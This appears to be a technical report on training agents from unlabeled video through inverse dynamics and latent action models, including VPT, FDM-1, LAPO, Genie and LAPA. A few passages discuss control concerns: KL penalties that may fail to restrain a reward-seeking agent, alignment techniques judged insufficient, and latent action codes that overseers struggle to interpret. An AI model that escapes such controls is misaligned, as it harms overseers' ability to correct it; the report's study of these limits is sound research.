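# Human behavior priors learned from unlabeled video

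## What is a behavior prior, and why learn one from video?

A behavior prior is a neural network that has learned to predict what people do and can act on its own predictions. Engineers run it as it is or use it as the starting point for further training. Video is an obvious source of training data because people have posted millions of hours of themselves playing games, editing films and coding live, but the videos don't record their actions, such as key presses and mouse movements.

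A video of Minecraft, a game in which players gather blocks and build with them, might show cracks spreading across a tree trunk until a block of wood pops loose. The video doesn't record that the player held down the left mouse button for three seconds while nudging the mouse to keep the trunk under the crosshair. OpenAI, which trained a Minecraft agent on such recordings, described them as a record of "what happened but not precisely how it was achieved". Text does record the writer's actions, because each next word in a document is itself the writer's next action.

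### Observations, actions and policies

An agent, human or machine, receives an observation at each time step and responds with an action. In Minecraft this happens twenty times a second. The observation is one frame of the screen, and the action is everything the player does with the mouse and keyboard during that frame. A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each possible action given what the agent has observed so far. Researchers write it π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), where aₜ and oₜ are the action and observation at time step t. A policy can't use future frames because the agent must act before they exist.

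Behavioral cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's next action. Over N recorded steps it minimizes

L = −(1/N) Σ ln π(aₜ* | o₁, …, oₜ),

where aₜ* is the action the person really took. If the policy gave that action a probability of 0.9, the step adds 0.11 to the sum; if it gave it 0.1, the step adds 2.3. Cloning needs no reward and no practice in the game, but it does need to know aₜ*, which is exactly what the video lacks.

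Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and training makes an action more likely when it is followed by more reward than expected. This can only strengthen things the agent already happens to do, and on some tasks a beginner's random attempts never earn a reward. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Minecraft. An agent already facing a tree trunk needs 60 consecutive attack actions to collect one log. If its policy presses the attack button with probability 1/2 in each frame, the chance of 60 presses in a row is (1/2)⁶⁰, about one in a billion billion. At 20 frames a second, it would wait on average more than three billion years for its first log. When Baker and colleagues ran reinforcement learning from random initial weights, the agent never learned to collect logs reliably,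 though it occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves. Its goal was a diamond pickaxe, which takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions.

Part of the obstacle is the interface. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) made mining easier to learn by giving their Minecraft agent a "channel attack" action that repeated the attack for a fixed number of steps. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) showed that reinforcement learning from scratch can work in Minecraft. Their agent, Dreamer, practices inside its own learned model of the game, and it collected diamonds with no human data. But Dreamer also had an eased rule for breaking blocks. The earlier preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), explains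 that a policy that samples its actions at random has trouble keeping a key pressed for long. Even with that help, Dreamer took around nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for an expert, Scientific American (2025) reported. Random exploration gets almost nowhere when the agent has a plain mouse and keyboard and the reward comes only after a long run of correct actions, as in a great deal of ordinary computer work.

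A behavior prior replaces random tries with ones that are more likely to succeed. The term comes from statistics, where a prior is the distribution assumed before seeing the evidence. Here it is the distribution over actions before any reward has shaped them. *Parrot* (2020) uses the term for a distribution over actions in a given state, fitted to data from earlier tasks, so that even a random draw tends to do something useful. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports large speedups on complex tasks from priors that capture solutions to related tasks. Neither definition requires the behavior to be human, but a prior learned from video of people may include other human habits along with the useful ones.

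The main reason to learn from video is that there is so much of it. Chess, Go and StarCraft have large archives of recorded moves, but most activities do not. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, which introduces the computer-use system FDM-1, puts the largest open dataset of labeled computer use at under 20 hours of full-rate video. The company's own corpus of unlabeled screen recordings contains 11 million hours.

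### Two routes from video to a policy

Both ways of filling in the missing actions rest on models of how the world changes from one frame to the next.

An inverse dynamics model (IDM) infers an action from the observations before and after it, p(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₊₁). If a tree trunk is intact in the first observation and cracked in the second, the model should return "attack".

A forward dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and an action, p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ). Given an intact trunk and the action "attack", it should predict a cracked trunk.

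Standard Intelligence calls the policy inside FDM-1 a "forward dynamics model," although it predicts actions rather than frames. This report uses the term in its usual sense.

One approach is to train an inverse dynamics model (IDM) on a little video with recorded keypresses, use it to label much more video without them, and train a policy to imitate the labeled actions, as Baker and colleagues did. The other approach needs no labels at the start. It learns a code for each change between frames, called a latent action, and trains a policy to predict the codes. A small decoder then turns the codes into keypresses. *Learning to Act without Actions* (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023) obtains such codes by training an inverse model and a forward model together.

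Each route has a precursor from 2018. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) let an agent act at random before it saw any demonstration. Because the agent knew its own actions, its experience could train an IDM to infer which action best explains each change of state. Torabi and colleagues then used the IDM to find the most probable action for every transition in a demonstration without actions, and trained a policy to imitate these inferred actions. In an optional loop, the policy collects more experience in the environment to improve the IDM, and the cycle repeats until the policy stops improving. They wanted most of the trial and error to happen before the demonstration, perhaps somewhere safe, because a car that learns by experimenting on city streets endangers people.

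An agent that presses buttons at random never chops down a tree, so its IDM has no examples of this to learn from. Baker and colleagues point out that the loop helps only if the cloned policy reaches the situations that the IDM labels badly. They avoided the problem by paying people to play while software recorded their key presses.

Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2018), in *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation*, published at a 2019 conference, started from the demonstrations instead. They compare their method to watching a friend play a video game. A watcher can learn the aim of the game and the kinds of move it allows, and needs the joystick only to find out which button does what. Their model takes a state and predicts one next state for each of a small set of latent actions. Training corrects only the prediction closest to what really happened. Suppose a character steps left or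 right equally often. If training corrected every prediction, the model would settle on the average, a character standing still. Correcting only the closest one lets one latent action come to stand for "left" and another for "right". The model also learns how probable each latent action is in each state, which amounts to a policy over latent actions. A few steps in the real environment are then enough to match latent actions to controls.

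On three classic control problems and a platform game, Edwards and colleagues' method matched the expert after little interaction and outperformed Torabi and colleagues' method. But Schmidt and Jiang found that it failed when it had to handle more than one level at a time in the games they tested, and they note that this kind of training can collapse onto a handful of codes.

### KL divergence

Any claim that an agent behaves like its demonstrators, or has drifted away from them, needs a measure of how far apart two policies are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions p and q over the same actions,

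KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ).

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose an agent holds or releases the attack button with even odds, p = (0.5, 0.5), where people facing the same tree hold it nine times in ten, q = (0.9, 0.1). Then

KL(p‖q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats,

KL(q‖p) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats.

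The direction matters because the measure is weighted by the distribution named first. With the agent first, the measure is large when the agent often does what people rarely do, and infinite if the agent ever does something that has zero probability under q. With the people first, it is large when the agent rarely does things that are common among people.

Behavioral cloning uses the people-first direction, because its loss is, up to a constant, the divergence of the policy from the demonstrators. A low divergence in this direction still leaves room for strange behavior. A policy that puts 1% of its probability on actions nobody would take, and otherwise copies people perfectly, has a divergence of only about 0.01 nats per step. Over the 24,000 actions of a 20-minute game, it would take about 240 such actions.

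Reinforcement learning can use a KL penalty to discourage an agent from departing from a reference policy. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first clone a policy from recorded Minecraft play, freeze a copy as the "behavioral prior", and continue training the original with rewards. Their training objective originally put the prior first in the KL divergence, but they put the agent's policy first to keep it closer to reasonable behavior.

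### Skill, manner and bounds

People who call an agent "human-like" may mean any of several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Human-level skill describes an agent's results, however it achieves them. Baker and colleagues call their final agent human-level at mining diamonds because it gets one in almost 20% of ten-minute games, compared with 15% for human players with the same goal. Programs have beaten people at chess, Go and Dota 2, but *CogniPlay* (2025) points out that calling them human-like for that would be an overstatement. Dreamer is an even clearer case of skill with no human source, since it found diamonds without seeing a person play.

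Human-like manner is about how the behavior looks. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) counts an agent as human-like if observers cannot tell it from human players. This standard is hard to apply because people play in very different styles. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that human-like behavior is not a single well-defined category. It proposes ruling out the pointless loops and jittery back-and-forth that strike people as robotic, and accepting what remains.

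In a small experiment, the more skilled computer players did not always seem more human. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three kinds of computer team. One followed a behavior tree, which is a decision script; another used reinforcement learning alone; and the third combined reinforcement learning with a language model that planned. The scripted team won 13.3% of its games against the humans and the team using only reinforcement learning won 1.1%, yet five participants picked the latter as the most human-like and only one picked the scripted team. The other nine chose the team with the planner, which also won most often. With only 15 participants, these counts could easily change in a larger study, and no team scored above neutral for human-likeness.

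Behavior is bounded if it stays within what the demonstrators did or plausibly would do. Bounded behavior can be unskilled, since a policy cloned from beginners could stay within what they would do and still play very badly. An agent could move the mouse like a human while dismantling a stranger's house, which none of its demonstrators would have done, so humanlike movement doesn't make behavior bounded. Bounded behavior can also be bad, because the bounds depend on who was in the videos, and Baker and colleagues warn that such models may emulate inappropriate behavior.

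The phrase "plausibly would do" makes the definition awkward, because an agent will meet situations that no recording covers. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) formalize it by comparing what happens when the imitator acts with what would have happened had the demonstrator acted the whole time. Their imitator starts out ignorant and can query the demonstrator, which it does less often as it learns. For such an imitator, they prove an upper limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely under the demonstrator, including any disaster that meets this condition. The result does not require the imitator to be skilled or to look human.

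The central question is how much a policy trained on video of people takes on their way of acting and the limits they keep to, and how much of either survives when developers go on to train it for skill. Developers do intend to train for skill. In *A Brief Fundraising Update*, Standard Intelligence says it expects superhuman performance on general computer tasks from video pretraining, and that current alignment techniques are insufficient to steer a model that learns as well as a person does. There is a case for optimism about imitation alone. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could threaten human survival, and reject them all. They are much less hopeful about adding reward. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that a KL penalty toward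 an imitative policy may fail to control an agent that pursues reward.

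## How does an inverse dynamics model label video with actions?

Baker and colleagues trained an inverse dynamics model on fewer than 2,000 hours of recorded Minecraft play, used it to label about 70,000 hours of video with actions, and then trained a policy to imitate the labeled video. Later systems for other games and for office software mostly follow the same steps.

### Video PreTraining step by step

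The team hired players through the freelancing site Upwork at $20 an hour. At first, the team told them only to play survival mode as they normally would. In this mode, a player starts with nothing and has to gather or make every item. A modified copy of the game recorded the picture and the players' inputs. The players didn't need to be good, because an IDM only has to learn what the controls do, so the advertisement didn't require experience.

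The IDM is a network with half a billion weights. It takes 128 consecutive frames, or 6.4 seconds of play. For each frame, it outputs whether each key is down and how far the mouse moved in each direction, as one of 11 step sizes. The first layer combines every frame with the two before it and the two after it, which Baker and colleagues found extremely important for accuracy. Later layers combine each frame with all the others.

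The unlabeled video came from searches for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners", which turned up about 270,000 hours. Much of it was unusable because it showed another game mode or had the streamer's face in a corner. Crowd workers sorted 8,800 still frames into clean survival play, survival play with clutter on the screen, and everything else, which cost about $320. A classifier trained on their labels then checked three frames from each second of video. The team kept clean stretches of at least five seconds from videos that were at least 80% clean, which left about 70,000 hours.

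The IDM then labeled these hours of video in 128-frame windows. At the end of a window it has no later frames to use, so the team moved the window forward 64 frames at a time and kept only the labels for the middle 64. Every label is therefore based on at least a second and a half of footage on each side, except at the very start and end of a video.

The last step was behavioral cloning. The policy has nearly the same architecture as the IDM but no access to later frames. For a clip of T frames, training minimizes

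Σₜ −ln π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), where aₜ ~ p_IDM(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T).

The policy is trained with the ordinary behavioral cloning loss, using the IDM's predicted actions in place of recorded ones. The IDM uses the whole clip to predict each action, while the policy must predict the same action from past frames alone. Training the policy took about nine days on 720 GPUs.

Early clones often did nothing in more than 95% of frames, whereas people do nothing in 35%, because they are waiting for something or have stepped away. The team deleted the idle frames from the training data, and the clones crafted more. Later tests suggested that deleting only runs of three or more idle frames works slightly better. Both methods give the policy less chance to learn when people pause, which is a drawback if the aim is to copy how people behave.

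Even with no idle frames in the data, some clones idled a lot because they decided on each key separately. Suppose half the players in some situation move forward and attack, and the other half move left and drop an item. Each of the four keys is down half the time. A policy that chooses each key independently at those rates presses nothing one time in 16, which no player did, and produces one of the two real combinations only one time in eight. Baker and colleagues instead had the policy choose among 8,461 combinations of keys, with a second choice for where to move the mouse.

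### Why later frames make the task easier

On contractor recordings held back from training, the best IDM predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movement. It was about 100 times as data-efficient as a policy cloned from the same recordings.

Baker and colleagues argue that inferring an action from video is easier than predicting it, because a game's mechanics are much simpler than its players' behavior. A player in front of a tree might chop it, walk around it or open the inventory, and a policy has to infer the player's goal to predict which. An inverse dynamics model also receives the next frames, and if they show a crack in the bark, it can infer that the player was chopping.

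Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *D2E*, tested how much the later frames matter. They trained one IDM on recordings from many games and varied how much later footage it received. With none, it got 39% of keyboard actions right, and its estimates of horizontal mouse movement barely correlated with the real movements (0.11). With a tenth of a second of later footage, keyboard accuracy rose to 73% and the mouse correlation to 0.80. Doubling that to a fifth of a second left keyboard accuracy almost unchanged.

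The IDM needs less data than a policy even though it has more inputs, and more inputs usually require more examples. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (Morin, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons.

The rule the IDM has to learn is often simpler than the policy. Take a maze in which the state s is the walker's position (x, y) and s′ is the position one step later. If s′ − s = (1, 0), the walker went right; if it is (−1, 0), the walker went left. The same subtraction works in a maze of any size, and even a linear classifier learned it perfectly. No linear classifier could learn the policy, which has to contain the whole route to the exit. The IDM also doesn't need the walker's destination. When Morin and colleagues moved the exit between runs, a policy that wasn't given the exit's location could not become fully accurate, while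 the IDM worked without it.

The other reason is that the IDM's target is less random. On an open grid with the goal in the opposite corner, going right and going down are equally good, so an expert may choose between them at random. A cloned policy then gets contradictory examples for the same square. The IDM doesn't, because it is also given the next square, which shows which way the expert moved. In general, knowing the next state can't make the action harder to guess on average, which in terms of entropy (a measure of uncertainty) is H(a | s, s′) ≤ H(a | s).

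How much IDM labeling helps depends on the environment. Morin and colleagues compared it with plain cloning on 16 simple video games. It performed far better in nine and little or no better in the rest. The gains tended to be larger in games where the character moves only when the player acts than in games where momentum, gravity or a moving platform can also move it.

### What the cloned policy could do

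The labels don't need to be as good as the best IDM can make them. Baker and colleagues trained IDMs on different amounts of contractor data, had each one label the same videos of players starting in a new world, and trained a new policy on each set of labels by behavioral cloning. Policies crafted nothing when the IDM had trained on less than 10 hours of contractor data. They began making crafting tables, which players need for most tools, at 50 hours. They improved little or not at all beyond about 100 hours, which cost roughly $2,000 to record. The test covered only early skills, so longer and more delicate tasks may need better labels.

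The main policy, cloned from all 70,000 hours, then played hour-long games with no further training and no reward. It did the following:

- It chopped down trees, turned the logs into planks and the planks into crafting tables and sticks.
- It hunted animals, killed the zombies that come out at night, and gathered and ate berries and mushrooms.
- It picked flowers and made dyes from them.
- It found villages and took rare items from their chests.
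- It swam, crossed rough ground and "pillar jumped", a trick in which the player jumps and places a block underneath again and again to climb.

The cloned model crafted far less often than the contractors and never made a tool, although further cloning on narrower human data enabled it to make stone tools. It learned a strikingly varied set of skills from what people did in the videos, without anyone choosing or rewarding those skills.

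Policies trained on more video, from one hour up to the full 70,000, collected more logs and crafted more, and crafting tables only appeared above 5,000 hours. The comparison isn't quite clean, because policies with up to 1,000 hours trained on the contractors' real actions while the others trained on IDM labels. The policy trained on all 70,000 hours was also about seven times larger than the rest. But the trend also held after further cloning on recordings of people building houses, when only the policy that had started from the full collection made stone tools.

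### From Minecraft to office software

A computer screen suits an IDM well in some ways. For example, if a K appears in a document, someone probably pressed K. In February 2026, Standard Intelligence applied the method to computer use on a much larger scale. It trained an IDM on 40,000 hours of contractors' screen recordings, used the IDM to label its 11-million-hour corpus, and trained FDM-1's policy on part of the labeled corpus. The policy outputs key presses, key releases, scrolling and small mouse movements thirty times a second. Its video encoder fits nearly two hours of footage into a million-token context, whereas VPT's policy could look back about six seconds.

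FDM-1's IDM also works differently from VPT's. It is a masked diffusion model, which fills in blanks over several rounds. Its input is all the frames of a recording, with a blank wherever an action might go. In each round the model estimates every blank, fills in the ones it is most confident about, and uses them as evidence for the rest. An earlier version trained without this procedure made typos very often, probably because of a problem similar to the one with separate keys in Minecraft. If a blurry recording could show someone typing either "there" or "their", a model that picks each letter separately can produce "therr". Filling in the fourth letter first lets the model choose a fifth that fits.

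*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits the labeling between two models. The first finds each action in a tutorial video and marks when it starts and ends, and the second fills in details such as where the person clicked or what they typed. A language model then writes a short thought to go before each action, explaining its purpose. This process produced 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube videos.

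Lu and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on these steps and then on a cleaner set of human demonstrations. It completed 15.8% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified, compared with 9.3% for the same model trained only on the demonstrations. With half the video data, it completed 13.3%. Raising the limit from 20 to 50 steps per task increased the video-trained model's score from 14.1% to 15.8%, while the demonstration-only model stayed at 9.3%. Lu and colleagues attribute this difference to the long sequences in the videos, which would teach an agent to keep going after a mistake. The added thoughts, which came from a language model rather than the people on screen, may also have helped.

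Song, Song and colleagues (2025) trained the IDM in *Watch and Learn* without human recordings. A script took random actions on live web pages and logged 600,000 of them, with the screen before and after each. According to the supplement to the 2026 conference version, 45% of the actions were clicks, 20% were scrolls and 15% were mouse movements, with smaller shares of typing, waiting and releasing the mouse button. The typed text came from a list of about 5,000 common English words. Unlike in Minecraft, where random actions never fell a tree, a single random click on a web page often has a visible effect.

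The IDM then labeled 53,125 tutorial videos covering 69 applications. Training on the labeled videos raised one general-purpose model from 1.9% to 13.0% on OSWorld-Verified, and a model already specialized in computer use from 27.3% to 31.1%.

### Reading the buttons off the screen

Some gamers display a picture of their controller in a corner of their videos, with each button lighting up as they press it. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of such videos, so they could read the actions from the picture instead of inferring them from the gameplay.

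The software finds the controller shown on screen by comparing frames with about 300 templates. A second model then reads the buttons and joystick positions. To train this model, the team pasted controller pictures with random button states onto game footage, which produced eight million labeled frames without hand labeling. On recordings where the true inputs were known, the model read buttons correctly in 96% of frames and joystick positions with an R² of 0.84.

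The raw data again led to a policy that did nothing too often, so Magne and colleagues kept only stretches in which the player was using the controller at least half the time. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. They also covered up the controller shown in the corner of the screen before training the policy, which could otherwise have copied the actions from it. The resulting policy completed a fair share of tasks in a range of games. The team also held one game out of pretraining and then trained on it with limited data. The pretrained policy did better on that game than one trained from scratch, by 10% on average across different amounts of data and by up to 52% on some tasks.

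This method can capture a button press that has no effect on the game. But it only works for people who choose to show their controllers, a habit that began among players who try to finish games as fast as possible.

### Where the labels go wrong

The maze example worked because its expert never walked into a wall. Someone who pushes against a wall stays where they are, and nothing in their position tells an IDM which way they pushed. In general, if the next frame looks the same whatever the person did, then

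p(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₊₁) = p(aₜ | oₜ).

When an action leaves no visible evidence in the video, seeing later frames no longer helps an inverse dynamics model (IDM). It has to guess what people usually do in that situation, which is the same prediction a policy has to make. The documentation for p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, an openly released model for labeling screen recordings, warns that the model can miss actions that leave no visual evidence and invent ones that never happened.

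Such errors are concentrated in particular actions. On test recordings, Lu and colleagues' detector found 80% of scrolls and 76% of clicks but only 8% of single key presses, and more than half of the key presses it reported were wrong. Song and colleagues' IDM has no label for keyboard shortcuts because its only actions are click, release, scroll, type, wait and move.

Copying a sentence usually changes nothing on the screen, and the evidence of it appears only when the person pastes the sentence, perhaps minutes later. FDM-1's IDM can connect the two events because it processes minutes of video at once. An IDM with a short window can't connect events that far apart. VPT's window covers 6.4 seconds, and p(doom)'s covers ten screenshots spanning two seconds.

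Other errors come from settings that the video doesn't show. The same movement of the hand turns the view further on a computer with higher mouse sensitivity. When Choi and colleagues tried their IDM on Battlefield 6, a game it had not trained on, the scale of its predicted mouse movements was off by a factor of more than three. A short labeled sample at the start corrected the scale almost exactly. Magne and colleagues list a similar problem with controllers. Players can reassign the buttons, so the same press can do different things in different videos.

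Reported figures may also overstate accuracy on web video, because researchers can usually test an IDM only on recordings where they know the actions. VPT's 90.6% comes from recordings of contractors who all played with the same graphics settings, and Song and colleagues' 91.7% comes from pages that their own script had browsed. The people in the web videos had different settings and habits. Lu and colleagues did check labels on real tutorials, where reviewers judged that 66% of 500 labeled actions would plausibly have produced the change on the screen.

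One remedy is to correct the IDM's labels where a better measurement exists. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) turns videos of human hands into synthetic videos of a robot doing the same task, and an IDM labels these with robot movements. The IDM located the wrist less accurately than a separate reconstruction of the hand did, so the researchers used the reconstruction to correct the wrist positions and kept the IDM's labels for the fingers.

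### What wrong labels teach the policy

A policy cloned from labeled video copies the demonstrators as the IDM interprets them. Morin and colleagues show what this means in the limit of unlimited video and a sufficiently large network. Let v(s′ | s) be how often people move from situation s to s′, and h(a | s, s′) the IDM's guess about the action in between. The cloned policy becomes

π(a | s) = ∫ h(a | s, s′) v(s′ | s) ds′,

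which is the IDM's guess averaged over everything people do next. If the IDM were perfect, this would be exactly the demonstrators' own policy. If it isn't, more video won't help, because the error is part of what the policy is learning. Suppose people press Enter in 10% of the situations of some kind, and the IDM catches 8% of those presses and never reports a false one. The policy will press Enter in 0.8% of them, however many videos it trains on.

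Morin and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the IDM's errors can move the cloned policy from the demonstrators. In this setting, the policy's average KL divergence from the demonstrators is no greater than that of the learned IDM from a perfect one. The average covers only the situations the demonstrators were in.

Whether the IDM samples each label or picks the most likely action also affects the policy. If players crouch 30% of the time in a situation where crouching is invisible, an IDM that picks the most likely action will never label it, and the policy will never crouch. Sampling the label, as in VPT's objective, keeps crouching at 30% but puts it at the wrong moments. Missing a copy command does more harm, because the IDM still labels the paste that follows. The policy can then learn to paste without having copied anything, which people rarely do on purpose.

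A label can also be correct but late, because controller displays lag slightly behind the player, as Magne and colleagues note. If the label for a jump falls on a frame where the character has already left the ground, the policy may learn to press the jump button when the character is in the air.

Song and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that label quality matters. They labeled the same videos in two ways. Their own IDM got 91.7% of actions right on their test set, while an earlier method that relied on an existing computer-use agent got 72.3%. Before training on the videos, a model specialized in computer use completed 18.1% of a set of Windows tasks. Training with the IDM's labels raised this to 24.0%, while training with the earlier method's labels lowered it to 12.9%.

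FDM-1 shows that the effect of training on IDM labels depends on the skill. Standard Intelligence compared policies trained on contractors' real actions with policies trained on IDM labels. The IDM-trained policies were better at hitting targets with the mouse and operating menus and buttons, but they improved more slowly at typing and verbal tasks. The company blames noise in the labels and is considering a mixture of both kinds of data. Typing leaves little room for error. If each letter of a ten-letter word has a 95% chance of being right, the whole word is right only 60% of the time, whereas a click that lands a few pixels off usually still hits the button. But the contractors may also have typed more than the people in the web videos, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

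Choi and colleagues found a similar split when they moved from games to robots. They pretrained a model on 259 hours of human recordings, with or without another 1,055 hours of YouTube gameplay labeled by their IDM, and then trained it on robot tasks. The extra video raised success at simulated navigation from 75.3% to 83.3%, but lowered success on a test of handling objects from 96.6% to 92.2%. They attributed the drop to the greater precision that handling objects requires.

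## How can actions be inferred without any action labels?

A latent action model (LAM) learns latent actions from unlabeled video. The standard design is Latent Action Policies (LAPO), by Schmidt and Jiang.

### Two models joined by a narrow code

In LAPO, the inverse dynamics model receives the frames before and after an action and outputs a code z. The forward dynamics model receives only the earlier frames and the code, and has to rebuild the frame that followed:

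zₜ = IDM(oₜ₋₁, oₜ, oₜ₊₁)

ôₜ₊₁ = FDM(oₜ₋₁, oₜ, zₜ)

Training adjusts both networks together to reduce a single error, the squared difference between the rebuilt frame and the real one:

L = ‖ôₜ₊₁ − oₜ₊₁‖².

The inverse model never receives a real action. It can reduce the prediction error only by passing on information that the forward model can't infer from the earlier frames.

If z is large enough to hold a whole frame, the inverse model can copy the next frame into z, and the forward model can copy it out again. The error falls to zero, but z is no more useful than the frame itself. A narrow z prevents this. The forward model already has the walls, the scenery and the character's position, so repeating them in z would waste limited space. The forward model lacks only the difference between the two frames, and in a game without randomness, the player's action is a very short description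 of that difference.

LAPO narrows the code by vector quantization, which replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook. If the inverse network outputs h and the codebook contains e₁, …, e_K, then

z = the eᵢ with the smallest distance ‖h − eᵢ‖.

Choosing one of K entries conveys at most log₂ K bits. But a tiny change in h usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the error gives the inverse network no hint about which way to adjust. The usual remedy is the straight-through gradient. The model quantizes as normal when it computes the code, but when it computes corrections, it treats z as if it were simply h. The codebook has to learn as well. *Remember what you did?* (2026), which quantizes a robot's memory, gives the standard loss for this:

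‖sg[h] − z‖² + β‖h − sg[z]‖²,

where sg marks a quantity that the training step holds fixed. The left-hand term moves the chosen entry toward the network's output, and the right-hand term keeps the output close to the entry. LAPO moves the entries with a running average instead of the left-hand term.

LAPO's latent action has eight parts, each chosen from 64 codebook entries, for a total of 48 bits. This is far more than it takes to encode a game controller's input, but far less than it takes to encode a picture. When Schmidt and Jiang removed the quantization, the forward model rebuilt frames more accurately but the agents that learned from the codes performed worse, so lower reconstruction error doesn't always mean a better action code.

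### A character with three moves

Suppose the videos show a character on a row of numbered squares who steps left, steps right or stays put, each a third of the time. If the character is on square 5 and the forward model gets no code, its best prediction for the next square is 5, with an average squared error of 2/3. With two codes, one can stand for "left" while the other covers both "stay" and "right". The best prediction for the shared code is 5.5, and the average error falls to 1/6. With three codes, the error falls to zero, so training pushes the codes to match the three moves. The codes have no names, which makes them hard for an overseer to interpret, and the code for "left" in one training run may mean "right" in the next.

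The same code can also mean different actions in different places. Suppose the code is the remainder when the new square's number is divided by three. From square 5, the codes for left, stay and right are 1, 2 and 0. From square 6, they are 2, 0 and 1, so code 2 means "stay" on square 5 but "left" on square 6. The forward model can still rebuild every frame perfectly because it is also given the character's previous position.

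Schmidt and Jiang use quantization partly to discourage such schemes, because the model has to reuse a limited set of codes throughout the game. They tested LAPO on the 16 games of Procgen, a benchmark in which a program generates the levels. In seven of the games, the codes formed clear clusters that matched the true actions, although one game had four clusters for each action. The clusters were more fragmented in games that show only part of the level. In those games, each step reveals scenery that the forward model can't predict, so the code has to carry some of it. Moving backgrounds also take up space in the code for this reason.

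Like an IDM, a LAM can't detect a push against a wall, so it gives the push the same code as staying put. If a jump begins a few frames after the key press, the code for jumping also comes late.

### From codes to controls

Once the LAM is trained, its inverse model labels the whole video collection with codes. A latent policy then learns by behavioral cloning to predict the code from the current frame, with the loss ‖π(oₜ) − zₜ‖². A game doesn't accept codes, so an action decoder d, trained on pairs of codes and real actions, converts the policy's output into a real action, d(π(oₜ)). In the example with three moves, three labeled steps could be enough, one for each code.

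If the agent can practice in the game, it can collect these pairs itself and learn from reward at the same time. Schmidt and Jiang did both, keeping most of the policy fixed and training only its last layers.

Schmidt and Jiang's Procgen tests used videos of expert agents trained by reinforcement learning, not people, so the results show how well codes can transmit a skilled policy but not whether they transmit a human way of playing. With fewer than 256 labeled steps and no practice, the decoded policy did as well as an agent trained from scratch for four million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Additional labels eventually stopped helping. Schmidt and Jiang think this is probably because the decoder receives the code without the frame, so it can't tell which action a code means when that depends on where the character is.

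After four million steps of practice with reward, LAPO's agents matched expert performance on average, while PPO trained from scratch reached 44% of it. LAPO's agents beat the expert in nine of the 16 games. They did so because of the reward, since cloning only trains a policy to match its demonstrator.

### Genie and LAPA

Genie (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind system, applied the idea to 30,000 hours of public videos of two-dimensional platform games. To let people play in the worlds it generates from video, it uses only eight codes. The player picks a code, and a large video model generates the next frame. Players have to find out by trial what each code does, but its meaning stays the same from one generated world to another.

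Bruce and colleagues also used the codes to train an agent for CoinRun, a Procgen game that was almost certainly not in the training videos. The LAM labeled videos of expert play with codes, and a policy learned to predict those codes. With 200 samples labeled with true actions to match codes to buttons, the policy solved as many levels as one trained to imitate the expert's true actions. The matching did not depend on the current frame, so the codes must have kept roughly the same meaning throughout an unfamiliar game. A separate model trained on robot videos learned codes for movements such as up, down and left.

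*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (Ye, Jang and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to robots that follow written instructions. Its system, LAPA, describes each change between video frames with four codes from a vocabulary of eight, giving 8⁴ = 4,096 possible latent actions. A vision-language model with seven billion weights learns to predict the codes from an image and an instruction. Ye and colleagues then replace the model's output layer with one for robot movements and continue training on labeled demonstrations, using 150 for each task in their real-world tests.

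They also compared latent actions with IDM labeling in a simulation where a robot arm pushes blocks. The table gives success rates on familiar objects and instructions, and every row uses the same base model.

| Pretraining | 1,000 labeled demonstrations, same setting | 7,000 labeled demonstrations of one type of task | 1,000 labeled demonstrations, pretraining on real-world video |
|---|---|---|---|
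| None | 15.6% | 27.2% | 15.6% |
| Video labeled by an IDM | 44.0% | 72.0% | 18.0% |
| Latent actions | 62.0% | 73.2% | 33.6% |
| True actions | 77.0% | 77.0% | 64.8% |

Latent actions had a clear advantage when labels were scarce. With 7,000 labeled demonstrations, the IDM's labels were about as useful as latent actions, probably because the IDM had more examples to learn from. When the pretraining videos showed the real world and the labels came from the simulation, the IDM's labels hardly helped. An IDM has to apply what it learned from labeled recordings to different-looking video, whereas a LAM learns its codes from that video directly.

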